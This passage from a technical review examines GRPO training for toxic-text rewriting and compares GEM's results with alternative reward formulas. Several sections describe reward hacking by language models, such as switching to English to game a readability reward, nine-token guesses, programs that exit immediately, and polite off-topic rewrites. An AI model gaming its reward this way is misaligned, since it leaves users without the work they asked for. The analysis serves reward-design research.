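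These are probably slips in the write-up, since the researchers trained with TRL, a public software library, and kept most of its default settings. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the default is one update per round of sampling. In that case ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect, which casts some doubt on the researchers' suggestion that clipping helped to preserve fluency. The strength of the penalty is also unclear, because they do not report β and TRL now leaves the penalty out unless the user sets β to a non-zero value.

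### Four rewrites of one sentence

The following example uses a group of four invented rewrites to show how the advantages work. It uses the reward Yu and colleagues settled on, 5 × NonToxic + Sim, where NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless and Sim is the rewrite's similarity to the input.

| Rewrite | NonToxic | Sim | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy, still abusive | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.48 | −1.72 |
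| Faithful, still a little sharp | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5.35 | 0.56 |
| Faithful, milder | 0.97 | 0.75 | 5.60 | 0.71 |
| Polite remark about something else | 0.99 | 0.20 | 5.15 | 0.45 |

The average reward is 4.40 and the standard deviation is 1.69. GRPO makes the polite remark more likely even though it has lost the original meaning, because the abusive copy lowers the average so much that any harmless output scores above it. The polite remark's advantage is not far below that of the sharper faithful rewrite.

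If the model had replaced the copy with a third faithful rewrite, with a NonToxic score of 0.92 and a Sim of 0.84, the average reward would rise to 5.39. The polite remark's advantage would then fall from 0.45 to −1.45, although its reward would stay the same. Groups like this should become more common as training removes abusive copies, so further training should partly correct the mistake.

GRPO does not correct this error when every faithful rewrite still sounds hostile. A faithful version of an angry complaint, with a NonToxic score of 0.80 and a Sim of 0.85, gets 4.85, less than the remark's 5.15, so GRPO will favor the remark in any group that contains both. Wang's minimum similarity of 0.72 would exclude the remark and keep the other three rewrites in the table, but Wang uses it to choose among finished candidates, not to train a model.

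### How Yu and colleagues trained their rewriter

Yu and colleagues published their system, GEM, at EMNLP 2025, a natural language processing conference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already tuned to follow instructions.

The first stage was SFT on human rewrites. The researchers randomly drew 2,186 training pairs from ParaDetox, a fifth of the total, and kept the 2,011 in which the rewrite had a similarity of at least 0.5 to the toxic sentence. They used so few because they worried that a model trained on every pair would memorise particular rewrites and later produce less varied groups.

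In the second stage, they applied GRPO to the toxic sentences of the whole training set, without the human rewrites. The model went through the sentences five times and wrote four rewrites of each sentence per pass, or roughly 220,000 in total. A single GPU was enough, partly because they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. They sampled at a temperature of 2.0. This takes the square root of each next-token probability and rescales the results, so a choice between two tokens at 90% and 10% becomes 75% and 25%. High temperatures produce more varied rewrites, but also more strange ones.

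A Sentence-BERT model, which converts sentences into vectors much as LaBSE does, supplied the similarity score. For toxicity, the researchers trained a classifier based on BERT, a small, older language model. They say that their method needs only 20% of the annotated data, but it may have used more. They trained the classifier on "the training set", and if that means ParaDetox, its non-toxic examples were presumably the human rewrites, including those left out of SFT. A classifier doesn't need matched pairs, though, so other harmless text might have worked too.

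### Results on ParaDetox

The table shows scores out of 100 on 671 test sentences. FL, the older kind of fluency score, is the share of outputs that a classifier labels as grammatical. The ParaDetox system is a small rewriter released with the dataset.

| System | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| YOPO | 82.27 | 89.40 | 87.03 | 62.56 |
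| DetoxLLM | 95.38 | 59.15 | 97.62 | 54.70 |
| ParaDetox | 90.31 | 85.77 | 88.97 | 67.83 |
| Llama, five examples in the prompt | 66.32 | 58.58 | 96.72 | 37.49 |
| Llama, SFT on all pairs | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Llama, SFT then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Qwen, SFT on all pairs | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
| Qwen, SFT then GRPO | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |

For Llama, the version with GRPO passed the toxicity classifier on 644 sentences, compared with 578 for SFT alone. Similarity fell by less than a point, so toxicity dropped with little loss of meaning, at least as measured by SIM. Fluency suffered more, with 32 fewer outputs accepted as grammatical. The reward contains no term for fluency, and the researchers list this loss among their limitations. For Qwen, J rose by only 1.32 points.

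Yu and colleagues used different models for the reward and the evaluation. The STA classifier is a RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw data, and SIM comes from a different sentence encoder. This makes the results more convincing than if the model had been trained against the same scores used to evaluate it.

The lead over earlier systems is less secure. Llama with GRPO beats ParaDetox by 1.78 points of J on 671 sentences, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, according to a rough calculation that treats the two systems' scores as independent. The lead also depends on the settings. The researchers tried eight alternatives for Llama, varying the share of pairs used for SFT, the similarity threshold and the weight on non-toxicity, and seven of them scored below ParaDetox. Because they compared the settings on the test sentences themselves, the final choice may partly fit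 those sentences.

They also write that their method outperforms human annotators on all four metrics. This is literally true for Llama, but the margin is three sentences on STA and one on FL. Nearly all of the difference in J comes from SIM, which favours light editing. No human judges compared the two sets of rewrites.

### Results on other datasets

Yu and colleagues then tested the same models, without further training, on two datasets from other sources. One was the DetoxLLM dataset, whose inputs contain usernames, links and emojis. The other was a detoxification dataset hosted on Hugging Face.

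| System | DetoxLLM data: STA | SIM | J | Hugging Face data: STA | SIM | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own rewrites | 97.13 | 44.93 | 42.97 | 60.20 | 74.02 | 40.00 |
| ParaDetox | 59.27 | 84.20 | 41.43 | 78.00 | 91.92 | 65.50 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.04 | 49.41 | 46.08 | 94.20 | 61.02 | 55.63 |
| Llama, SFT on all pairs | 64.49 | 78.46 | 44.47 | 86.40 | 83.88 | 68.73 |
| Llama, SFT then GRPO | 71.02 | 83.29 | 51.34 | 89.00 | 85.43 | 72.65 |
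| Qwen, SFT on all pairs | 64.49 | 76.45 | 40.57 | 83.20 | 86.02 | 65.60 |
| Qwen, SFT then GRPO | 73.89 | 79.57 | 51.94 | 91.20 | 84.09 | 71.39 |

This is the better evidence for GRPO. The versions with GRPO beat SFT alone by 3.9 to 11.4 points of J, and three of these four gains exceed the corresponding gain on ParaDetox. On the DetoxLLM data, both GRPO models removed more toxicity than their SFT versions and also stayed closer to the input, as measured by similarity. They also beat DetoxLLM on its own dataset, but that is because DetoxLLM changes the input so much. The classifier still labeled more than a quarter of their rewrites on that dataset toxic, against 5% of DetoxLLM's.

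The researchers conclude that GRPO is the main source of this generalisation, citing earlier work that argues SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. They may be right, but the GRPO models also received feedback from a toxicity classifier, which the SFT models never had. A useful control would have been to sample several candidates per sentence from the SFT model and train on the one with the highest reward. The researchers add that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly because the training data contain little of it.

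### What SFT contributes

To find out how much each stage mattered, they removed parts of the procedure for Llama one at a time.

| Version | STA | SIM | FL | J | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.27 | 52.44 | 98.98 | 30.16 | 278 |
| GRPO only | 78.09 | 70.24 | 96.86 | 52.73 | 99 |
| SFT without the similarity filter, then GRPO | 94.78 | 82.32 | 87.18 | 67.61 | none reported |
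| Full method | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 | none reported |

Without SFT, J falls from 69.61 to 52.73, and the model refuses to rewrite 99 of the 671 sentences. The refusals come from its earlier safety training, which makes it more likely to decline tasks involving abusive text. Yu and colleagues count a refusal as a failure on STA and exclude it from SIM and FL.

With this way of counting, STA rose only because the model refused less often after GRPO. The untrained model answered 393 inputs, and 391 of its answers passed the toxicity classifier. After GRPO it answered 572, and 524 passed, so the share of answers that passed fell from 99.5% to 91.6%. GRPO also improved meaning preservation, with similarity rising from 52 to 70. Before training, the model removed toxicity by rewriting whole sentences, and GRPO moved it towards lighter edits.

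GRPO probably failed to remove the remaining refusals because a refusal can still earn a high reward. A polite refusal is harmless, so it might score 0.99 on NonToxic and 0.10 on Sim, for a reward of 5.05. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.85 needs a NonToxic score above 0.84 to earn more. If the model refuses a sentence all four times, the group contains no rewrite to reinforce. SFT solves this problem by training the model on about 2,000 examples of the task.

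The evidence for filtering the SFT pairs is weaker. Yu and colleagues report that removing the filter caused a notable drop in similarity, but SIM fell only from 82.39 to 82.32, and most of the change was in STA and FL. The results at different thresholds are also erratic:

| Similarity threshold | Pairs kept | J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,186 | 67.61 |
| 0.4 | 2,094 | 64.53 |
| 0.5 | 2,011 | 69.61 |
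| 0.6 | 1,869 | 67.05 |

Discarding the 92 least similar pairs lowered J by 3 points, and discarding another 83 raised it by 5. Variation of a few points between training runs would explain this more simply than the remaining bad pairs doing more harm than the worst ones, and repeated runs could have confirmed it. If that is the explanation, the filter's two-point benefit may be noise, but SFT's contribution of about 15 points is much too large to be.

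### Why a group with equal rewards teaches nothing

If all the rewrites in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The KL penalty still affects the update, but the reward doesn't, however good or bad the rewrites were.

This is common with pass-or-fail rewards. If each output passes with probability p, the whole group agrees with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

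Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. Using solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. The share could be higher for a detoxifier, because Llama passed the toxicity classifier 86% of the time after SFT alone. At that rate, a pass-or-fail reward would leave at least 55% of groups of four silent, or 85% if the pass rate were 96%. Many of these groups would contain both faithful and unfaithful rewrites, which would all receive the same reward.

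Bay and Yearick also prove an exact result for pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose that k of the G outputs pass. For each output, take the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction that makes it more likely. Let s₊ be the average of these gradients over the outputs that passed, and s₋ the average over those that failed. GRPO's update for the group, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, is then

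σ · ( s₊ − s₋ ), where σ = √( k(G − k) ) / G

and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of four, σ is 0.5 when two outputs pass, 0.43 when one or three pass, and 0 when all or none do. The model therefore learns most from inputs on which it succeeds about half the time.

*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for mathematical reasoning, discards every question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because those groups give no training signal. It keeps sampling until the batch is full, a method called dynamic sampling. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 30% accuracy with plain GRPO and 50% with all of DAPO's changes. Dynamic sampling, the last change added, accounted for 8 of those 20 points.

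*DAPO* also raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 has room to reach only 0.012 in one step, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. The higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room and keeps the model's outputs varied. In a rewriter, an unlikely token might be an apt replacement for a slur. The change matters only if the software makes several updates per round of sampling.

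More SFT did not always help. J was 68.54 with 10% of the pairs and 69.61 with 20%, but it fell to about 67.3 with 30% and 40%. Yu and colleagues think a model with more SFT gets every rewrite in a group right, so the rewrites all score the same and their advantages are zero. This explanation doesn't fit their reward very well, because the reward adds a probability to a cosine similarity, and two differently worded rewrites will almost never score exactly the same.

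Dynamic sampling would do little for a graded reward. The version in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, a software module for GRPO training, keeps any prompt whose rewards have a non-zero standard deviation. It works with graded rewards but would keep nearly every group, even those whose rewards barely differ. A rewriter would need a higher minimum standard deviation, comparable to the minimum toxicity gap that Arif and colleagues required of their DPO pairs.

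### Dividing by the standard deviation

With graded rewards, the larger risk is that small differences in reward count too much. In the group with the abusive copy, the milder faithful rewrite had a reward 0.45 higher than the polite remark, and their advantages differed by 0.27. In the group with a third faithful rewrite, the same reward gap produced an advantage difference of 2.77, because the standard deviation was a tenth as large.

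In that example, the magnification helped because it penalised the remark. But suppose four good rewrites score 5.60, 5.61, 5.60 and 5.61. Their advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the update discourages two of them as strongly as if they had been much worse. A difference of 0.01 in reward corresponds to a difference of 0.002 in the classifier's probability, which adding or removing a comma could cause.

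*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes the related criticism that the division gives extra weight to questions whose answers receive nearly equal rewards. In mathematics, these are the very easy and very hard questions. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the original four-rewrite example, the advantages would become −2.92, 0.96, 1.21 and 0.76. In the group of four good rewrites, they would shrink to ±0.005, and the update would barely change the model.

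Dr. GRPO also stops averaging over the tokens of each output. This averaging makes the update stronger for each token of a short output. With equal positive advantages, a token in a 5-token rewrite gets four times the update of a token in a 20-token rewrite. The averaging therefore favours shorter outputs among good answers and penalises longer ones less among bad answers. In mathematics, this showed up as wrong answers that kept getting longer. In rewriting, the model might instead learn to drop part of what the writer said. The similarity term works against this, and rewrites differ less in length than mathematical solutions do, so the effect may be small. Yu and colleagues kept both the averaging and the division.

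For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick show that removing the division gives hard inputs less weight, because Dr. GRPO scales the update by σ² instead of σ. If one output in eight passes, GRPO's update is 66% as strong as it would be if half passed, and Dr. GRPO's is 44% as strong. In a simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled. For a rewriter, the hard prompts might be those whose abuse is hardest to separate from their content.

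There is little evidence from outside mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to express uncertainty faithfully, and dropping the division raised the model's score by 0.06 on average across tasks. Yu and colleagues used the same model, and the task also concerns wording, which is a reason to try Dr. GRPO on detoxification. However, Dr. GRPO would not correct a faulty reward. The polite remark in the original example still has a positive advantage without the division.

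### Reinforcement learning before and after GRPO

In 2024, Najafi and colleagues used PPO to train ToxiCleanse RL, a detoxification rewriter based on Mistral. The reward was the raw score an XLM-R classifier gave to the non-toxic class, minus a KL penalty. For example, the classifier might score a harmless text +3.5 and a toxic one −2.8. Yu and colleagues overlook this work when they claim to have introduced reinforcement learning to detoxification.

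| ToxiCleanse RL | STA | SIM | ChrF | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, SFT | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.518 |
| English, SFT then PPO | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.541 |
| Russian, SFT | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.470 |
| Russian, SFT then PPO | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.499 |

Oddly, non-toxicity hardly changed even though it was all the reward measured, while similarity and overlap with human rewrites improved by as much or more. PPO may have made the model edit more lightly for reasons unrelated to the reward, or the differences may be partly noise. In the human evaluation at the 2024 shared task, the system placed second in English with a score of 0.89 and seventh in Russian with 0.70. Najafi and colleagues describe a reward based on both similarity and toxicity in their introduction, but in their conclusion they leave the similarity reward to future work.

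Yu and colleagues also call themselves the first to optimise detoxification and meaning together. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) had combined style change and meaning preservation six years earlier, for the wider problem of changing a text's style. Its reward was the harmonic mean of a style classifier's score and the probability that a second model, working in the opposite direction, could reconstruct the original sentence from the rewrite. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. The narrower claim that Yu and colleagues were the first to use GRPO for rewriting toxic text appears to be correct.

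No newer rewriter trained with GRPO seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest work from that year is on continuing text rather than rewriting it. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, to produce less biased text, using about 21,000 prompts and groups of four outputs. The reward came from a RoBERTa model with 0.1 billion parameters. To train this reward model, the researchers had three large language models pick the most and least biased sentences in sets of four, then converted the choices into scores between 0 and 1.

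Reddy and colleagues argue that comparison within a group suits a subjective quality like bias, because nobody has to define a perfectly unbiased answer. Even if all four completions are biased, the least biased one gets a positive advantage, so the model can still learn from the group. For the same reason, GRPO can make a biased completion more likely, as it did with the polite remark.

They also report that the standard deviation of the reward during training averaged 0.067 with GRPO and 0.143 with PPO, which they take as a sign of stability. The two numbers may not be comparable, because some libraries, such as TRL, log the standard deviation within groups of answers to the same prompt, which vary less than answers to different prompts. A low value can also mean that the four completions have become alike, which leaves the model less to learn from.

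Of the three methods compared, GRPO gave the lowest toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But the reward model scores only how biased a completion is, not whether it responds to the prompt.

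## Combining the reward for non-toxicity with the reward for meaning

GRPO requires a single reward for each rewrite, but a rewrite should both be non-toxic and preserve the original meaning. Researchers therefore have to choose a score for meaning and a formula for combining it with the toxicity score. Yu and colleagues used a weighted sum, 5 × NonToxic + Sim. Both the weight and the type of formula affect which rewrites training makes more likely, and no formula can correct for a similarity score that measures meaning poorly.

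### Why the two goals conflict

Some toxic words only add emphasis, so removing them changes the meaning little, but others carry the content or the stance. In the human study in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote each of 60 sentences twice, once changing only the marked toxic words and once with no limit on what it could change. One sentence called someone a waste of space and included a swear word. The narrow edit deleted the swear word and kept the insult. The freer version was "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", and annotators preferred it by 25 to 4. But when the sentence called someone a liar and a fraud, the freer version turned the accusation into a possible misunderstanding, and annotators preferred the narrow edit by 23 to 8.

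Overall, the annotators favoured the freer version for 39 sentences and the narrow edit for 15. A weighted score can favour either version, depending on the weights. Among 30 of the sentences, the narrow edit scored higher on 26 when only similarity counted and on 7 when only toxicity reduction counted.

Embedding similarity, the usual score for meaning, penalises harmless rewording and can miss a reversed stance. In the same study, one narrow edit changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment", which turns criticism into praise by changing only one word.

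*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested this kind of error on political opinions. GPT-4o wrote two variants of each opinion, one that agreed with it in different words and one that reversed it in nearly the same words. A good measure of stance would rate the agreeing variant as more similar to the original. The best of four common encoders did so in 48% of 875 cases. Another, all-mpnet-base, which is from the same Sentence-BERT family as the encoder in Yu and colleagues' reward, did so in 8%. Blair and colleagues designed these texts to expose the problem, so ordinary rewrites should cause fewer errors. However, GRPO reinforces whatever scores well, so if the policy happens to write a non-toxic rewrite that reverses the meaning, training will make such rewrites more likely.

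An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, can catch some changes in meaning that a similarity score misses. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) used one to check two modes of rewriting emotionally charged text. Average similarity was almost the same in both modes (0.846 and 0.827), but the model judged 95.1% of rewrites to be entailed in one mode and 27.8% in the other. Most of the difference came from information added by the second mode, and few rewrites contradicted the original. The study also found almost no correlation between similarity and how much a rewrite calmed the text, and concluded that calming a text does not conflict with preserving its meaning. The lack of correlation is weak evidence for this, because the similarity score barely reflected the added information.

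### Changing the weight

Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with four values of λ, the weight on non-toxicity. The last column multiplies the average STA and SIM.

| λ | STA | SIM | FL | J | STA × SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.85 | 84.54 | 85.54 | 67.23 | 78.5 |
| 3 | 94.34 | 83.99 | 85.54 | 67.52 | 79.2 |
| 5 | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 | 79.1 |
| 7 | 95.23 | 82.62 | 85.84 | 67.26 | 78.7 |

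Raising λ from 1 to 5 increases STA from 92.85 to 95.98, or 21 more of the 671 test sentences, and lowers SIM from 84.54 to 82.39. This trade-off is expected, but the changes are small for a fivefold increase in weight. At λ = 7, STA falls to 95.23. The researchers suggest that the reward classifier misses some subtle toxicity that the test classifier detects, so extra weight on the reward cannot remove it. That could explain why STA stops rising. The drop is only five sentences in a single training run and may be noise.

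J is highest at λ = 5 mainly because of fluency, which the reward does not measure. When fluency is left out of J, the four settings are within 0.8 points of each other, so the sweep gives little reason to prefer λ = 5 to λ = 1. Including a toxicity term seems to matter more than its weight, since STA is almost 7 points higher even at λ = 1 than after SFT on all the pairs.

The weight may matter so little because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If all four rewrites are about equally harmless, similarity determines their advantages at any of these weights. This may be common, since most rewrites are harmless after SFT.

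### The four rewrites again

The weight λ matters more in a mixed group, such as the four invented rewrites used earlier to explain GRPO. At λ = 5, the polite but off-topic rewrite had a positive advantage. The table also shows the advantages at λ = 1, and those from normalising each score separately before summing the scores.

| Rewrite | NonToxic | Sim | λ = 5 | λ = 1 | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
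| Near-copy, still abusive | 0.10 | 0.98 | −1.72 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| Faithful, still a little sharp | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Faithful, milder | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Polite remark about something else | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.81 | −0.99 |

At λ = 1, the rewards are 1.08, 1.75, 1.72 and 1.19, with an average of 1.435 and a standard deviation of 0.303. The remark's reward is now below average, so GRPO makes the remark less likely. In this group, the remark's advantage is negative for any λ below about 2. SFT had probably made such remarks rare, because if Llama had often written them during training, λ = 5 should have lowered SIM by more than two points.

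Separate normalisation subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation for that type of score. The remark gets 0.674 for non-toxicity and −1.666 for similarity, for a total of −0.992.

### Why the most variable reward dominates

Separate normalisation is the idea behind MO-GRPO, or multi-objective GRPO. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, first worked out how strongly each reward influences ordinary GRPO. When GRPO adds several rewards together, the correlation between reward Rᵢ and the advantage A, for large groups, is

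Corr(Rᵢ, A) = ( σᵢ² + Σ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) ) / ( σ · σᵢ )

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of Rᵢ, σ is that of the total, and the sum covers the covariances of Rᵢ with the other rewards. If the rewards are unrelated, this is just σᵢ / σ, so the reward that varies most has the most influence.

Across the four rewrites, the standard deviation is 1.86 for 5 × NonToxic and 0.30 for Sim. At λ = 5, the advantages correlate at 0.99 with non-toxicity and −0.49 with similarity, so GRPO tends to favour less similar rewrites in this group, even though similarity is part of the reward. At λ = 1, the correlations are 0.63 and 0.24. Normalising the two rewards separately makes both correlations 0.44, and λ then has no effect unless it is applied after normalising.

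Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation, with BLEURT as the reward for accuracy and jReadability as the reward for how easy the Japanese was to read. They also had GPT-4o mini compare each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
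| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to raise its readability score by answering in simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. Something similar happened in Chinese, where 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. A rewriter could likewise avoid toxicity by changing the subject.

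Changing the reward to heavily penalize text in the wrong language solved most of the problem without MO-GRPO. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o mini rated GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

The preference figures also warrant some caution. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, MO-GRPO left BLEURT at 0.67 and raised jReadability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. The judge's choices must have depended on something neither reward measured, and no human readers checked them.

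Separate normalisation can also magnify trivial differences. In the earlier variant of the example, where a third faithful rewrite replaces the abusive copy, the NonToxic scores range only from 0.90 to 0.99. MO-GRPO stretches this range until it counts as much as the large gap in similarity. The meaningless remark gets −0.48 and the sharper faithful rewrite gets −0.53, so MO-GRPO ranks the remark higher. The ordinary sum at λ = 5 gives −1.45 and −0.22, which is the right order. Ichihara and colleagues found that normalising with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated before training, also prevented reward hacking in translation. That would avoid this problem because the scale would not shrink in groups with similar scores.

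### When one reward is easier to earn

Giving rewards equal influence is not enough if one is much easier to earn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward separately, then normalise the combined advantages across the whole batch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to keep its answers short, though its accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by little more than a percentage point on the AIME competition problems. Only cutting it to 0.25 clearly increased that share.

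Letting only correct answers earn the length reward worked better. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Removing the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, did not solve the problem of combining rewards. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task that required correct use of software tools and a particular output format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced the correct format, compared with 76% of the time under ordinary GRPO.

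*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) proved that a class of reward formulas favours the easier reward. Its model has two pass-or-fail rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy can do nothing useful or choose one of two other actions.

- The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns both rewards with probability η.
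- The primary action also earns both with probability η. When it doesn't, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and otherwise earns nothing.

A formula f is symmetric if it treats the rewards interchangeably, as an unweighted sum does. Let f(1,0) be the value of earning one reward and f(0,0) the value of earning neither. The auxiliary action's average reward then exceeds the primary action's by

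(1 − η) · (1 − ρ) · ( f(1,0) − f(0,0) )

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the formula gives some credit for a single success. By the theorem, GRPO's average update then drives the probability of the auxiliary action towards 1, whatever the starting policy. For example, let ρ be 0.9 and η be 0.1, and start with the primary action nine times as likely as the auxiliary one. The primary action earns its reward 91% of the time, but the probability of the auxiliary action still approaches 1. The proof leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and a strong penalty could keep the policy closer to its starting point.

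A smaller weight on the auxiliary reward does not reliably prevent this, because GRPO's normalisation can cancel the weight. Suppose four answers to a problem are all wrong and only one is brief. With a brevity reward of 0.1, the four rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and the brief answer's advantage is 1.73. Raising the brevity reward to 1 leaves that advantage unchanged.

The remedy is a gate, which Li and colleagues call trust-anchored gating (TAG). With two rewards and its default setting, the formula is

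R = R_P · (1 + R_A) / 2

where R_P is the primary reward and R_A is the auxiliary one. A failure on the primary reward always scores 0, primary success alone scores 0.5, and success on both scores 1. The researchers proved that in the same model, training with this formula leads to the primary action.

They then trained several models on mathematics in two settings. In one, answers under 200 tokens earned the auxiliary reward. In the other, any negative final answer earned it, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct, was 0.076 before training.

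| Reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average length in tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Sum of both | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Reward only if both succeed | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the sum, the model stopped solving the problems and wrote nine-token guesses. The gate kept most of the accuracy while shortening the answers by 44%. The weighted sum worked for negative answers on this model but failed on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where pass@4 fell to 0.040. In programming tasks, models trained with the sum learned to write programs that exited immediately without solving the problem, while the gate again kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone.

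MO-GRPO failed here, although it had worked in translation. It corrects for differences in scale between rewards, but these two rewards were already on the same scale. They differed in how easily the model could increase them.

### What this means for detoxification

Li and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, so applying their result to detoxification is an inference. The polite remark resembles their case most closely, since it earns the non-toxicity reward almost every time. But the theorem assumes that both actions are equally likely to earn both rewards. A polite remark about the weather almost never preserves the meaning of an insult, while a rewriter trained with SFT often earns both rewards. If a faithful attempt earns both rewards 80% of the time and one otherwise, its unweighted sum averages 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the remark, so training should favour the faithful attempt.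 The theorem is a greater concern for inputs whose abuse is hard to separate from their content, because attempts to rewrite them rarely earn both rewards.

It is also unclear which reward should be primary. A harmless but unrelated remark still gets 0.5 if non-toxicity is primary, as does a copy of an abusive input if meaning is primary. Correctness in mathematics has no comparable shortcut. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose as primary the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. They assume that at least one reward has no easy shortcut that the starting model rarely uses. In rewriting, both goals have shortcuts, although a rewriter already keeps most of the input's words, so copying may not be a large change.

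A formula that requires success on both goals would avoid this choice. It failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, but the untrained Qwen3-4B gave an answer that was both correct and brief only 0.3% of the time, so it had few successes to learn from. Lucky short guesses also counted as successes. After SFT, a rewriter should succeed at both goals far more often, so the same formula might work better.

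### Sums, products, thresholds and gates

The next table applies three other formulas to the original four rewrites.

- The product is NonToxic × Sim.
- The added threshold is 5 × NonToxic, plus 0.5 if Sim is at least 0.70 and minus 0.5 if not.
- The gate gives NonToxic if Sim is at least 0.70 and zero if not.

| Rewrite | Product | Added threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy, still abusive | −1.16 | −1.70 | −0.88 |
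| Faithful, still a little sharp | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Faithful, milder | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.07 |
| Polite remark about something else | −0.83 | 0.29 | −1.11 |

**Products.** Unlike a sum, a product is low whenever either score is low. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GRPO to design molecules, combines its rewards with a geometric mean (a root of their product), which it describes as a smooth version of taking the lowest score. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, adds a small floor to its geometric mean so that one low score cannot reduce the reward to zero. It notes that this does not guarantee improvement on every goal. In rewriting, a product can favour light editing. A rewrite with a NonToxic score of 0.80 and a Sim of 0.95 gets 0.76, while the milder faithful rewrite gets 0.73, even though the first is more likely to be toxic.

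**Thresholds.** A threshold removes the incentive to copy, because extra similarity above the limit adds no reward. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trained a model to rewrite sentences so that they became harder to translate. In earlier versions, the reward kept rising as similarity approached 1. To avoid pushing the model towards near-copies, a later version instead added 0.5 if similarity reached 0.70 and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. However, an output can fail the threshold and still score well if the threshold is only one term in a sum. In the table, the remark still has a positive advantage, because failing the threshold lowers the reward by 1 point and non-toxicity can add 5.

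**Gates.** The gate makes meaning a requirement, since a rewrite below the limit for meaning gets a reward of 0 however harmless it is. It also handles groups in which every faithful rewrite still sounds hostile. An angry but faithful complaint with a NonToxic score of 0.80 gets 0.80, while the polite remark gets 0 because it falls below the limit. However, if every rewrite in a group falls below the limit, the group provides no learning signal.

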